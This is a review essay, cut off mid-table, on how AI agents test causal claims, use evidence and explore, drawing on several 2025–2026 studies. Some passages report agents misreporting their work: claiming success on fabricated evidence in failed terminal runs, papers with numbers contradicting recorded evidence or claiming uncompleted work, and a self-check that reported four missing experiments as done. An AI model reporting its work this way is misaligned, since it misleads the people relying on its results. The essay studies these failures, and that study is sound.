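*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a trace in which a Gemini agent acted on a false causal claim. The agent had to create a directory called `/srv/shared`. It began its command with `sudo`, which runs a command with administrator rights, and the terminal replied that `sudo` was not found. This meant only that the `sudo` program was missing, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission to create the directory and built one somewhere else. The agent's second command had probably created `/srv/shared`, since that command would run its second instruction only if the first succeeded, and the error came from the second.

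*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) includes a trace in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a compound from its spectra. The model attributed one signal to an acetyl group, a common cluster of atoms, and then measured the molecule's mass without first testing this interpretation. The interpretation may have been right, but the model could have checked it by simulating the spectrum of a candidate structure and seeing whether the signal matched.

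In another trace from the same study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed that a compound was an isopropyl ester and simulated its spectrum. The simulation showed a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real spectrum showed three. The model wrote that the compound therefore wasn't an isopropyl ester, but later submitted an isopropyl ester as its answer, on the grounds that simulations are approximate.

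The two chemical claims are about what a substance is rather than what an action will do, but the agent relies on them to choose its next test and final answer. The categories also overlap, since the Gemini agent never tested its false claim.

### Turning traces into graphs

Ríos-García and colleagues ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains. Four domains mostly involve following a procedure: simulating molecules, building model surfaces for catalysis, training a machine-learning model and operating an atomic force microscope. Three require the agent to infer something hidden, namely a molecule's structure, the ions in a solution or the layout of an electrical circuit. The eighth, planning how to synthesise a molecule, falls in between.

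The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B. Newer models have since overtaken all three. Each model ran in two simple scaffolds. In one, ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and tool requests as a single text. In the other, it requests tools through the provider's structured interface.

The researchers then turned a sample of the ReAct traces into graphs:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the parts of each message as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, a judgement about the evidence, or a commitment to an answer. Everything a tool returned counted as evidence.
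2. The same model drew arrows between related items. An arrow could run from a hypothesis to the test that addressed it, from a test to its result, from a result to a judgement it informed or a hypothesis it contradicted, or from a hypothesis to its revised version.
3. A program searched the graphs for patterns. An untested claim is a hypothesis with no arrow to a test, and ignored evidence is a result with no arrow to anything that used it.

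In the graph of the isopropyl trace, an arrow marks the contradiction, but no arrow leads on to a revised hypothesis.

| Pattern found at least once in a trace | All traces | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untested claim | 53% | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| Ignored evidence | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Revision after a refutation | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% | 13% | 2% | 6% |
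| Contradiction left unresolved | not reported | 23% | 24% | 8% |

In 71% of traces, the agent never revised any hypothesis. (The paper's appendix also quotes a conflicting set of rates, with revision after refutation in only 4% of Claude's traces and 1% of GPT-4o's. The table above follows the detailed results, which match the headline figures.)

These are percentages of traces, not claims. A trace counts as ignoring evidence if the agent leaves even one result unused, so longer traces are more likely to count. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the most tool calls of the three models and has the highest rate of ignored evidence. A tool's confirmation that it saved a file also counts as evidence, and an agent rarely has reason to mention it again. This may be why ignored evidence was more common in the procedural domains (82%) than in those that required inference (60%), where ignoring it matters more.

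The 26% is also a share of traces, some of which may have contained no refutation, so it does not measure how often agents revised their views when evidence refuted them. Comparing revisions with unresolved contradictions is more informative. Claude's traces contained a revision after refutation more often than an unresolved contradiction (41% against 23%), while for GPT-4o the two were about equally common.

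The labelling is another source of uncertainty. Three experts reviewed 25 traces and agreed with 95.7% of Claude's labels and arrows. This is good evidence that the arrows Claude drew were right, but weaker evidence that it drew all the arrows it should have. Claude was told to leave out anything uncertain. It also read the traces in windows of 20 messages, so it could have missed a result that the agent used 30 messages later. Missing arrows would make the agents look worse than they were, because they are what define a claim as untested or evidence as ignored.

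### Could an agent change its mind without writing it down?

A more basic objection is that the graphs record only what an agent writes. Claude was instructed not to infer hidden thoughts when labelling, so if a model used a result without mentioning it, the graph shows ignored evidence. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes an agent that went from hypotheses to tests to evidence, then to more hypotheses or tests, without writing down an updated belief. Its choice of the next test may well have reflected what it had just learned.

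The objection mainly weakens the figures for ignored evidence and for traces without a revision, because an agent can change its belief without writing that down. It doesn't affect the false claims, which are false whatever the agent wrote. An agent also can't test a chemical sample without leaving a record, because the test requires a tool and the trace records every tool call, although the agent can silently compare a hypothesis with results it already has.

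One way round it is to change the evidence and see whether the answer changes. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, did this with newer models and 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in individual cells. For each question they edited the data in three ways. One version kept the evidence for the right answer, another removed it, and the last made the data support a different option. They count an answer as *evidence-grounded* if the agent

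- answers the original question correctly,
- changes its answer or reports a lack of support when the evidence is gone, and
- switches to the newly supported option when the evidence points there.

This standard gives full credit for a silent update.

| Model | Correct with the data | Correct without any data | Followed reversed evidence | Evidence-grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
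| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

Edits that left the evidence intact changed the answers no more often than a rerun did, so the results are not just noise. In one run, the researchers had deleted the gene that identifies the cells lining blood vessels. The agent noticed that the gene was missing and chose it anyway, as the only option left. Across the Claude models, agents reported in 35% of runs without the evidence that the data were insufficient to answer the question, but they still gave the original answer in 84% of those runs.

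The agents could analyse the data. When Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the questions, the Claude agents followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58% with the real names. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to chance. The models often seem to have relied on prior knowledge of the genes, even when the data supported a different answer.

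Keeping the old answer is sometimes reasonable. A biologist might doubt data that contradicted a textbook, and a multiple-choice format pushes agents to pick an answer. But most runs that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict, and agents followed reversals that looked biologically ordinary only slightly more often (67%). So updates that agents made without writing them down can't account for all the missing updates. The results suggest that agents are most likely to neglect evidence on familiar questions, where they already have an answer.

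### How coding agents go wrong early

Zhao and colleagues studied more practical tasks that agents carry out by typing terminal commands. They analysed 1,794 runs, totalling more than 63,000 steps, across 89 tasks, three scaffolds and seven models: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3 Coder 480B, Kimi K2 Instruct and Devstral 2. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people checked each one against the full trace.

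In each of the 1,184 failed runs, the researchers identified the *decisive error*, the one that in hindsight determined the failure, and classified its cause:

| Cause of the decisive error | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| **Misuse of available information** | **57.9%** |
| Acting on an unverified assumption | 30.7% |
| Neglecting a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| Misreading a command's output | 4.4% |
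| Continuing despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
| Acting before a basic check | 3.7% |
| **Lack of knowledge or ability** | **32.8%** |
| Missing knowledge of a subject or tool | 24.0% |
| Failing to carry out a reasonable strategy | 8.8% |
| **Environment and other causes** | **9.4%** |

Zhao and colleagues call the first group *epistemic* errors. These were the largest group for every combination of model and scaffold, at 44% to 80% of failures. Not all of them are unsupported causal claims. An agent that forgets a requirement, for example, has lost track of its goal. Without those cases the share is about 43%, though some of the errors from missing knowledge would also involve false beliefs about what a command does.

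The decisive error usually came early, at a median of step 7 in runs with a median length of 27 steps. By about step 12, half the runs had passed the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble came at around step 16. In one run, GPT-5 tried to move into a project's directory at step 2, but the command left it where it was and printed nothing. GPT-5 took the lack of output to mean the command had worked, and built an entire website in the wrong directory. The first error message appeared at step 23, when it tried to save the work to the project. One information-gathering action, printing the current directory's name, would have exposed the mistake immediately.

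In 71% of the successful runs, the agent had recovered from at least one error, so mistakes alone did not separate these runs from the failed ones. Signs of an error also appeared about as often in both groups. But the agent responded to at least one such sign before it was too late in 92% of the successful runs, compared with 37% of the failed ones. Some of this difference follows from the definitions, because a run in which the agent noticed and fixed its error would usually not count as a failure.

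In 24% of failed runs, the agent detected a problem but misdiagnosed it and spent most of its remaining steps repairing the wrong thing. These runs accounted for 39% of all steps taken after the point of no recovery. In 26% of failed runs, the agent claimed success based on fabricated evidence, usually after recovery had become unlikely.

Catching such errors as they happen would be useful but is difficult. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read partial traces and judge whether a run was already beyond recovery. Its recall was 18.2%, rising to 28.8% when it also had the task's requirements. Without them, it often had no evidence that a confident, orderly run was heading for the wrong result.

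### Is the model or the scaffold to blame?

Ríos-García and colleagues attribute success mostly to the model. They gave each model separate questions about the facts and reasoning needed in each domain, estimated its abilities from the answers, and used those estimates to predict which runs would succeed. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation that their statistical model explained, the domain and breadth of the task for 30.1%, and the scaffold for only 1.5%.

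These shares concern success, not how agents handle evidence. The graphs came only from ReAct traces, so they can't show whether agents ignore less evidence in another scaffold. The study also compared only two scaffolds, both simple, and it acknowledges that more elaborate designs might do better.

They also started new runs partway through old ones. They copied either the first one or two steps of an earlier run or all but its last one or two, repeated the tool calls so that the environment matched, and let the agent continue. In the machine-learning domain, one or two steps from a successful run were enough to raise the success rate above normal. In spectroscopy, ion identification and synthesis planning, early steps did not help, and success rose only when the agent received nearly the whole solution.

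When agents started near the end of a failed run, their success rate fell to 12% or less in spectroscopy and ion identification but stayed at 40% or more in machine learning. The agents seem to have had trouble abandoning a mistaken approach. In the ion task, however, the copied steps had also used up some of a limited sample, leaving less for new tests. The researchers conclude that poor reasoning persists even when an agent receives a nearly complete successful trace, but the experiment can't establish this because it measured only success.

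In *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?*, Kim, Park and colleagues tested agents built on five models on 335 failures in telecom, banking and online-market systems. The agents had to name the faulty component, the time and the reason. One component often slows down because another has failed, so an agent has to trace the symptoms back to their source. Each model attempted every case, for 1,675 runs in total. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got all the required details right in 12.5% of cases, and the worst, Claude Sonnet 4, in 3.9%.

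A coding agent running Claude Opus 4.5 classified the failures by answering yes-or-no questions about each run, and the researchers checked its classifications. They found 12 types of failure, and these five bear most directly on evidence:

| Type of failure | Share of all runs | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreting what the data meant | 71.2% | 66.9–79.5% |
| Skipping a relevant component or measurement | 63.9% | 53.7–73.5% |
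| Mistaking a symptom for the cause | 39.9% | 34.2–45.4% |
| Relying on only one kind of data | 26.9% | 12.2–39.3% |
| Not checking a finding against another source | 18.6% | 11.9–35.4% |

Kim and colleagues blame the scaffold that all five models shared for the two most common failures, because both were frequent in every model. That doesn't follow, since the models could also share a weakness. Experiments in the same paper give mixed support for blaming the scaffold. Prompts that required explicit hypotheses made Claude Sonnet 4 look at more of the data, but neither these prompts nor warnings about common mistakes stopped it from misinterpreting data.

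Changing how information flowed through the scaffold had more effect. The original design divides the work between a controller, which reasons about the failure, and an executor, which writes and runs code. The controller receives only a summary of the results. Giving it the code and full output as well reduced communication failures by about 15 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 14 for GPT-5 mini.

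The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both scaffolds that Ríos-García and colleagues compared show the model its tool results, so switching between them changes little of the evidence it receives. A scaffold can clearly do harm by hiding those results, but showing them doesn't ensure that the model interprets them correctly.

### Seeing a cause where there is none

Evidence can be misinterpreted even when it is complete and fits on a page. Psychologists study this with *contingency judgements*, in which people see a series of cases and judge whether one thing causes another. Suppose 40 of 100 patients who take a pill recover, and so do 40 of 100 who don't take it. As with the nightly server restarts, the relevant measure is the difference between the two rates, which psychologists call ΔP. The difference is zero, so there is no evidence in these cases that the pill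 works. People often believe that it does, an error known as the *illusion of causality*.

*Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 1,000 medical scenarios in which ΔP was zero, meaning the outcome was equally likely with or without the treatment. Each scenario listed 20 to 100 patients, and the models rated the treatment's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The average rating was 75.7 for GPT-4o-mini, 40.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 33.1 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o-mini never gave a rating of 0, while Gemini gave one in 20.5% of cases.

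Knowing that some of the treatments work, such as paracetamol for fever, could justify a rating above 0, but this can't be the main explanation because the ratings were no lower for invented drugs and diseases. A better objection is that models may avoid the ends of a scale, which would make any rating look like an illusion. Carro and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they had no human comparison group and did not prompt the models to reason step by step. All three models are old, and an agent that can run code could calculate ΔP exactly. The result is better read as a warning about quick judgements from a list of cases than as an estimate of how current agents behave.

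### Ideas that look better than they work

A research proposal also claims that a method will cause an improvement. Testing that claim can take months, so reviewers usually judge the idea by how convincing it sounds. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, compared such judgements with what happened when the ideas were carried out. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them an idea about language technology, written either by a human expert or by an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out the ideas. Other experts then reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas came from.

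| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The model's ideas initially scored significantly higher than the human experts' ideas, but their scores then fell significantly more. They ended up lower, though with only 43 projects the difference was not statistically significant. The study therefore supports the claim that the initial scores overstated the quality of the model's ideas, but not the claim that those ideas were worse than the experts'.

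Human reviewers gave the first set of scores, so the gap shows that people overestimated the ideas but doesn't measure the model's confidence. An expert's approval of a plan is therefore weak evidence for its causal claims, at least when a model wrote the plan and nobody has tried it. The ideas came from a single old model and a single field, so the size of the gap may be different today.

### Newer agents on open research problems

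*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent agents on whole research projects. Scientists, nearly all with links to US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and set conditions that a good result must meet. Nine agents attempted each project, with no time limit, and each submitted a paper with its code and records. None of the 135 submissions met all the conditions.

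Most of the submissions also failed a check for honest reporting of the work. In 85 submissions the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed work it had not completed. The newer models did much better. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4, while Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 passed on none. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, which may have raised its score.

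The researchers read 64 of the traces themselves and found what they call lenient self-verification in 58. An agent does this when it treats a limited check as proof that it has met a broader requirement, or accepts a result despite evidence against it. Claude Fable 5, for instance, planned to test four methods at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program to check that every experiment had run, but based it on the incomplete schedule instead of the original plan. The program reported that all 41 runs were complete, and the agent relied on that report in later reviews, though four planned experiments had never run.

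*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) notes that people, too, rarely look for evidence against their own hypotheses unless they have had training. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Ríos-García and colleagues analysed the working records of human scientists in the same way. Their results therefore compare agents with a standard of good practice, and it is not known how often professionals meet that standard.

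## When do agents resort to unsystematic trial and error?

An agent without evidence for a causal claim can get some by acting and watching what happens. How much it learns depends on how it chooses what to try and whether it uses the results.

Suppose the agent with the slow web page has a list of eight possible fixes, only one of which works. It could do an *exhaustive search*, trying the fixes one at a time, timing the page after each and undoing any that don't help. It doesn't need a theory of why the page is slow, and it will find the right fix as long as the timing is reliable. The agent could also use each result to narrow the list. If the page is just as slow with every image removed, for example, it can drop all the fixes that concern images. In *unsystematic* trial and error, the agent tries things without a hypothesis, changes several at once so that it can't tell which one mattered,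 or ignores what earlier tries showed.

A single failed action doesn't show whether an agent has resorted to unsystematic trial and error. *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) labels a failed command in a trace as exploration if it reveals something useful, such as a missing tool or a wrong path, and the agent adapts. It labels steps as noise if the agent keeps trying along a branch it has already ruled out.

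### Changing one thing at a time

The usual way to find out which of several things causes an effect is to change one, hold the others fixed and see whether the outcome changes. Researchers who study how people learn science call this the *control-of-variables strategy*.

*Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (Knežević, Neshaei and colleagues, 2026) includes a trace of an agent that changed every variable at once. The agent, running Llama 3.3 70B, had to work out how a number E depended on four variables that it could set. It began with A = 1, B = 2, C = 3 and D = 4, and E was 14. It then raised all four variables by 1, and E rose to 26. From this, the agent could not tell which variable was responsible for the increase. Next it changed all four again, to 3, 2, 1 and 6, and E fell to 12.

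All three results fit the equation E = A × B + C × D. If that was the hidden equation, changing one variable at a time from the starting values would have produced this:

| Change from the start | E | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| none | 14 | |
| A from 1 to 2 | 16 | +2 |
| B from 2 to 3 | 15 | +1 |
| C from 3 to 4 | 18 | +4 |
| D from 4 to 5 | 17 | +3 |

Raising A by 1 adds 2, the value of B, and raising B by 1 adds 1, the value of A. So A and B are probably multiplied together, and the same reasoning works for C and D. Five settings are enough to suggest the equation, and a sixth could test it.

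The strategy can fail when a problem has more than one cause. Suppose a slow query and oversized images would each keep the page above one second on their own. An agent that fixes one, checks only whether the page meets its target, and undoes the fix before trying the other will conclude that neither matters. When measurements vary from one run to the next, it also makes sense to repeat a test without changing anything. *Explore or Confirm?* (2026) found that agents did poorly at dividing a limited number of noisy measurements between testing new candidates and re-testing old ones.

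### Inferring a hidden equation

Knežević and colleagues gave agents 174 equations with three, four or five variables, built from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The variables had names like A and B, so that a model couldn't recognise a formula from physics. The seven models were Llama 3.1 8B, Vicuna 13B, Qwen2.5 14B and 32B, Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o. All date from 2024 or earlier, and none was trained to reason at length.

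An unguided agent could write down thoughts and hypotheses at any time and try up to 19 settings for an equation with three variables. In the guided version, the scaffold fixed the order of the steps and instructed the agent to change only one variable at a time. After each observation, it prompted the agent to state what had changed and how that had affected the output. The guided agent also received feedback on whether its hypothesis was correct, and it had up to three rounds of experiments with slightly fewer settings in total (16 for three variables).

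In the traces of three models, the two Qwen models and Llama 3.3 70B, only 21.6% of exploration steps changed exactly one variable when the models had no guidance or examples (8% for Qwen2.5 32B). With guidance, the average was 91.6%, but the guidance included an instruction to change one variable at a time, so this mainly shows that the models could follow it. Three worked examples without guidance raised the share to between 58% and 70%. The models were evidently able to experiment this way but seldom did so unprompted.

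The 21.6% may be a little low. Under the stated rule, a step is controlled if it changes one variable *from the previous setting*. An agent that resets the last variable to its starting value while changing the next, as in the table above, would appear to change two variables at once, even though each setting can be fairly compared with the start.

Guidance helped most models find more equations, but success stayed low:

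| Model | Unguided, no examples | Guided, no examples | Unguided, three examples | Guided, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.6% | 6.3% | 0.0% | 12.6% |
| Vicuna 13B | 1.1% | 0.6% | 2.3% | 3.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.2% | 15.5% | 12.6% | 17.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 4.0% | 9.8% | 8.6% | 13.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 6.3% | 20.1% | 20.1% | 25.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.6% | 24.7% | 22.4% | 25.3% |
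| GPT-4o | 16.1% | 19.5% | 20.1% | 21.8% |

Better experiments alone may not explain the better results, since giving these models good data did not reliably raise their success. In one of the paper's comparisons, the researchers gave some agents ready-made data in which one variable changed at a time and let others choose their own settings, with no other guidance in either case. They report consistent gains for most of the larger models, but their full results don't support this. Across the 21 combinations of model and number of examples, success with the ready-made data was higher in eight, lower in eight and the same in five.

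Three patterns in the traces may explain this. Among Qwen2.5 32B's unguided traces with more than one hypothesis, 44% contained a repeated hypothesis. Agents also patched equations that didn't fit. One changed A × B + C × D to A × B + C × D − 11, although the task allowed only variables and operators. When agents checked a hypothesis, they usually didn't calculate what it predicted. Without examples, 26% to 39% of their checks included a calculation.

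Part of the gain from guidance probably came from telling the model whether its guess was right. With only this check added to its unguided runs, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 16.1% to 19.5%, the same as with full guidance. Llama 3.3 70B hardly benefited from the check alone (13.2%, against 24.7% with full guidance), but it benefited from more rounds. It solved 27.6% of three-variable equations with one round of guidance and 41.4% with five. Each extra round gives the model new data and another guess, which the check rejects if it's wrong.

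Knowledge of the subject could make up for weak experiments. On a separate set of 26 scientific equations, Llama 3.3 70B found 38.5% when the variables were plain letters and all 26 when it was given their usual symbols and full names. An agent that recognizes a formula can recall it and use the data only to confirm it.

### Wandering without a purpose

Judging an agent's hypotheses requires reading its traces, which may not record what it is thinking. In *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) look only at the agent's actions. They distinguish *exploration* (looking for new information) from *exploitation* (using information the agent already has) and try to identify actions that make no sense as either.

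Their agents move around a grid and find out what a cell contains only by entering it. Some cells hold subtasks with meaningless labels, and an agent completes a subtask by visiting it after completing the ones it depends on. It may therefore have to remember a place and return later. The metric judges each move as follows:

1. It lists the cells worth heading for. If the final goal is ready to be completed, only that cell counts. Otherwise the list contains every unvisited cell the agent knows of and every known subtask that is ready.
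2. A move is an error if it brings the agent no closer to any cell on the list.
3. If there are several cells on the list, a move is also an error if it raises a *stale score*, S = c + e + n, which starts again from zero whenever the agent makes progress. Here c is the number of closed loops in the agent's path, e counts crossings between the same two cells after the second, and n counts visits to the same cell after the second.

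The stale score detects an agent that walks back and forth along a corridor with unvisited cells at both ends. Every step brings the agent closer to one end or the other, so distance alone would never show an error. On the third crossing between the same two cells, S rises from 0 to 1 and the metric records an error. The first two crossings don't raise the score because an efficient explorer may need to go back the way it came.

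An error counts as an exploration error if the only targets worth heading for were unvisited cells, as an exploitation error if they were all known subtasks, and as both if there were some of each. Park and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and the last two completed the task every time. Across the models, the logarithm of the exploration error accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, while that of the exploitation error accounted for 0.6%. This result follows partly from the task's design, since an agent that never finds a necessary subtask can't finish.

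Much of the unsystematic exploration came from poor record-keeping. When the scaffold supplied a running summary of visited cells, unvisited cells and subtasks, exploration errors fell by more than 80% for both models tested. The success rate rose from 63.0% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 51.9% to 88.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. A one-sentence instruction to prioritise exploration raised GPT-4.1's success rate to 80%, while one favouring exploitation lowered it to 50%.

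The metric can show that a move served no sensible strategy, but not whether the agent had a hypothesis. It also leaves out the hardest part of causal discovery, because the agent already knows what each move does. An agent that has to learn this from experience can also fail by settling too early on a mediocre option. In one task from *Failing to Explore* (2026), the agent queries points on an unknown landscape to find the highest. Qwen2.5 7B often settled on a local peak and spent most of its remaining queries nearby. All the models tested did worse than simple programs that first sampled widely and then concentrated on the best region.

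Training may encourage unsystematic trial and error. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) let models explore simulated environments without a task and counted how many of the important objects, places and states they found. Qwen3 4B found 28.5% of them, but only 18.8% after reinforcement learning that rewarded it for completing tasks. This is one small model, but the drop makes sense, because exploring adds no reward when a known routine already gets it.

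### Unfamiliar games

The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 tests whether agents can find out what their actions do. It consists of 135 simple games, each of which at least two people have solved without special training. Players receive no instructions and have to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. The score penalises blind trying. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for each level at launch was

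score = (human actions / agent's actions)², up to a maximum of 1,

where the human figure came from the second-best of ten first-time players. An agent that needs 100 actions where that person needed 10 scores 1%, not 10%. So a low score can mean that the agent solved a level wastefully as well as that it didn't solve it at all.

In spring 2026, ARC Prize reviewed 160 runs of its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. For the review, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, coding agents compared the models' reasoning with a written strategy for each game, and a person checked the findings.

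The most common problem was that a model identified what an action did but not what it was for. In one game, the player has to turn a container and dip it to reproduce a target picture. By its sixth step, Opus 4.7 had identified that one button turned the container and another poured paint, but it never combined these facts into a plan in which one action prepared for the other.

The models also applied rules from games they knew, including Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about combining keys for Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against bricks, and wasted its actions testing that idea. Familiar names had helped agents find scientific equations because the knowledge they recalled was correct, but these games only superficially resembled the ones the models knew, so the recalled rules misled them.

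Success could make matters worse by seeming to confirm a wrong theory. Another game was about pushing and matching shapes, but its first level was simple enough to complete by accident. Opus 4.7 completed it in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character. On the second level, the model treated that lucky result as proof, turned its theory into the rule "click each target to fill it", and never recovered.

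ARC Prize found that Opus 4.7 tended to settle quickly on a theory and keep acting on it even when it was wrong, whereas GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea but then considered others instead of acting on it. The analysis doesn't include how often each problem occurred. GPT-5.5's reasoning also came from a separate mode, because the standard test didn't return it.

Scores have risen enormously since then. The second column of scores comes from setups that let the model carry its reasoning from one move to the next:

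| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard setup | Setup that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | spring | 0.18% | |
| GPT-5.5 | spring | 0.43% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | |

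The December figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. GPT-6.2 Astra had already reached its scores in November. That month, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported 79% for Claude Fable 5.2.

Forgetting caused some of the early failures. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and short notes, but the oldest moves disappeared once the history grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. GPT-5.5's habit of reopening settled questions may have had a similar cause, but OpenAI didn't repeat the experiment with that model.

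Scores on the standard setup also rose from below 1% to above 80%, so better memory doesn't explain all of the improvement. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a model that experiments much more systematically. GPT-6 Astra wrote compact notes on objects, rules and unfinished plans in its own notation. When it could also run code, it built a simulation of one game and a program that compared the simulation's predictions with what happened. With its reasoning preserved, it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels, which it couldn't have done by trying buttons at random.

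It is less clear whether this skill carries over to other tasks. Claude Opus 5's developers could have trained it on similar puzzles, because the format was public by then. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports a private test of puzzle games in which Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before its first move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. ARC Prize also notes that its own games have fixed rules and definite goals, which real work often lacks.

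### Repeated actions in software repair

Fixing a bug resembles these games, except that the agent can read the code and run tests. Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, analysed 120 traces from three repair agents, RepairAgent, AutoCodeRover and OpenHands, all running on models that are now old. They labelled each action, for example as searching, writing a fix or running tests, and looked for four-action sequences that were more common in failed runs. Agents mixed exploration, explanation, fixes and tests in successful runs, while in failed runs they more often repeated the same action several times in a row with no follow-up, or wrote one fix after another without testing in between.

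An agent that writes a second fix without testing the first doesn't find out whether the first worked. If a later test fails, the agent can't tell which edit caused the failure. An experiment that changes several variables at once has the same problem.

A larger study, *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026), controlled for task difficulty by comparing 9,374 traces from 19 coding agents that attempted the same 500 bugs. The agents were built on 14 models, from GPT-4 to Claude 4 Sonnet and Kimi K2. On one bug, an agent running Claude 4 Sonnet browsed the code, reproduced the bug, made a single edit, checked it several times and succeeded in 37 actions. An agent with the same scaffold running GPT-4 found the right file, then edited it repeatedly, causing 28 syntax errors, and failed after 36 actions without running the project's tests.

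The pattern held more widely, and agents that gathered context before editing and spent more effort on checking succeeded more often. A long run is not in itself a sign of aimless trying. Each agent's failed runs tended to be longer than its successful ones, but this was because harder bugs take longer. When Mehtiyev and Assunção compared different agents on the same bug, the successful runs tended to be longer.

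These comparisons don't prove that checking causes success, since stronger models may both check more and write better fixes. Working systematically is also not enough on its own. Among the bugs that needed only small changes to a single file, there were 12 that none of the 19 agents could fix. The best agent found the right file in all 12 cases and edited it in 10, but it didn't understand how the faulty part interacted with the rest of the program.

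Repetition is at least easy to measure. *Agent Behavior Maps* (2026) uses the formula

repetition rate = (T − number of distinct actions) / (T − 1),

where T is the total number of actions. The rate is 0 if the agent never repeats itself and 1 if it does the same thing throughout. It takes no account of reasons, so rerunning the tests after each edit raises the rate even though each run gives new information. No such excuse is available for the agent in armincat (2026), *Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times*, which ran on GLM-5.2 and had access to a tool that showed only the first 20 rows of a result.

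### When trying things is rational

Developers often try things without a theory, and they are often right to. Restarting a frozen program takes seconds, while finding out why it froze might take a day. An agent that always diagnosed the problem first would waste a lot of time. The question is therefore how much an agent loses by working less systematically.

In the example of the eight candidate fixes, assume that each is equally likely to be the one that works. An agent that forgets what it has tried and picks at random has a 1 in 8 chance each time, so it needs 8 tries on average. An agent that never repeats a fix is equally likely to succeed on any try from the first to the eighth, so it needs 4.5 on average. If one diagnostic test can first narrow the list to two candidates, the agent needs an average of 2.5 steps, including the test.

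Remembering which fixes have failed saves 3.5 tries and takes almost no effort, so it's hard to defend an agent that repeats a failed fix when nothing has changed. The diagnostic test saves 3 tries, so it's worth running only if it takes less effort than 3 tries. This saving is again the value of information, measured in tries. If each fix takes a second and the test takes an hour, the agent should work through the list of fixes instead.

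That conclusion assumes that wrong fixes do no harm. Suppose instead that each attempt at a wrong fix has a 10% chance of doing permanent damage, such as deleting data that nobody has backed up:

| Method | Average number of steps | Average number of wrong fixes | Chance of permanent damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, with forgetting | 8 | 7 | 41% |
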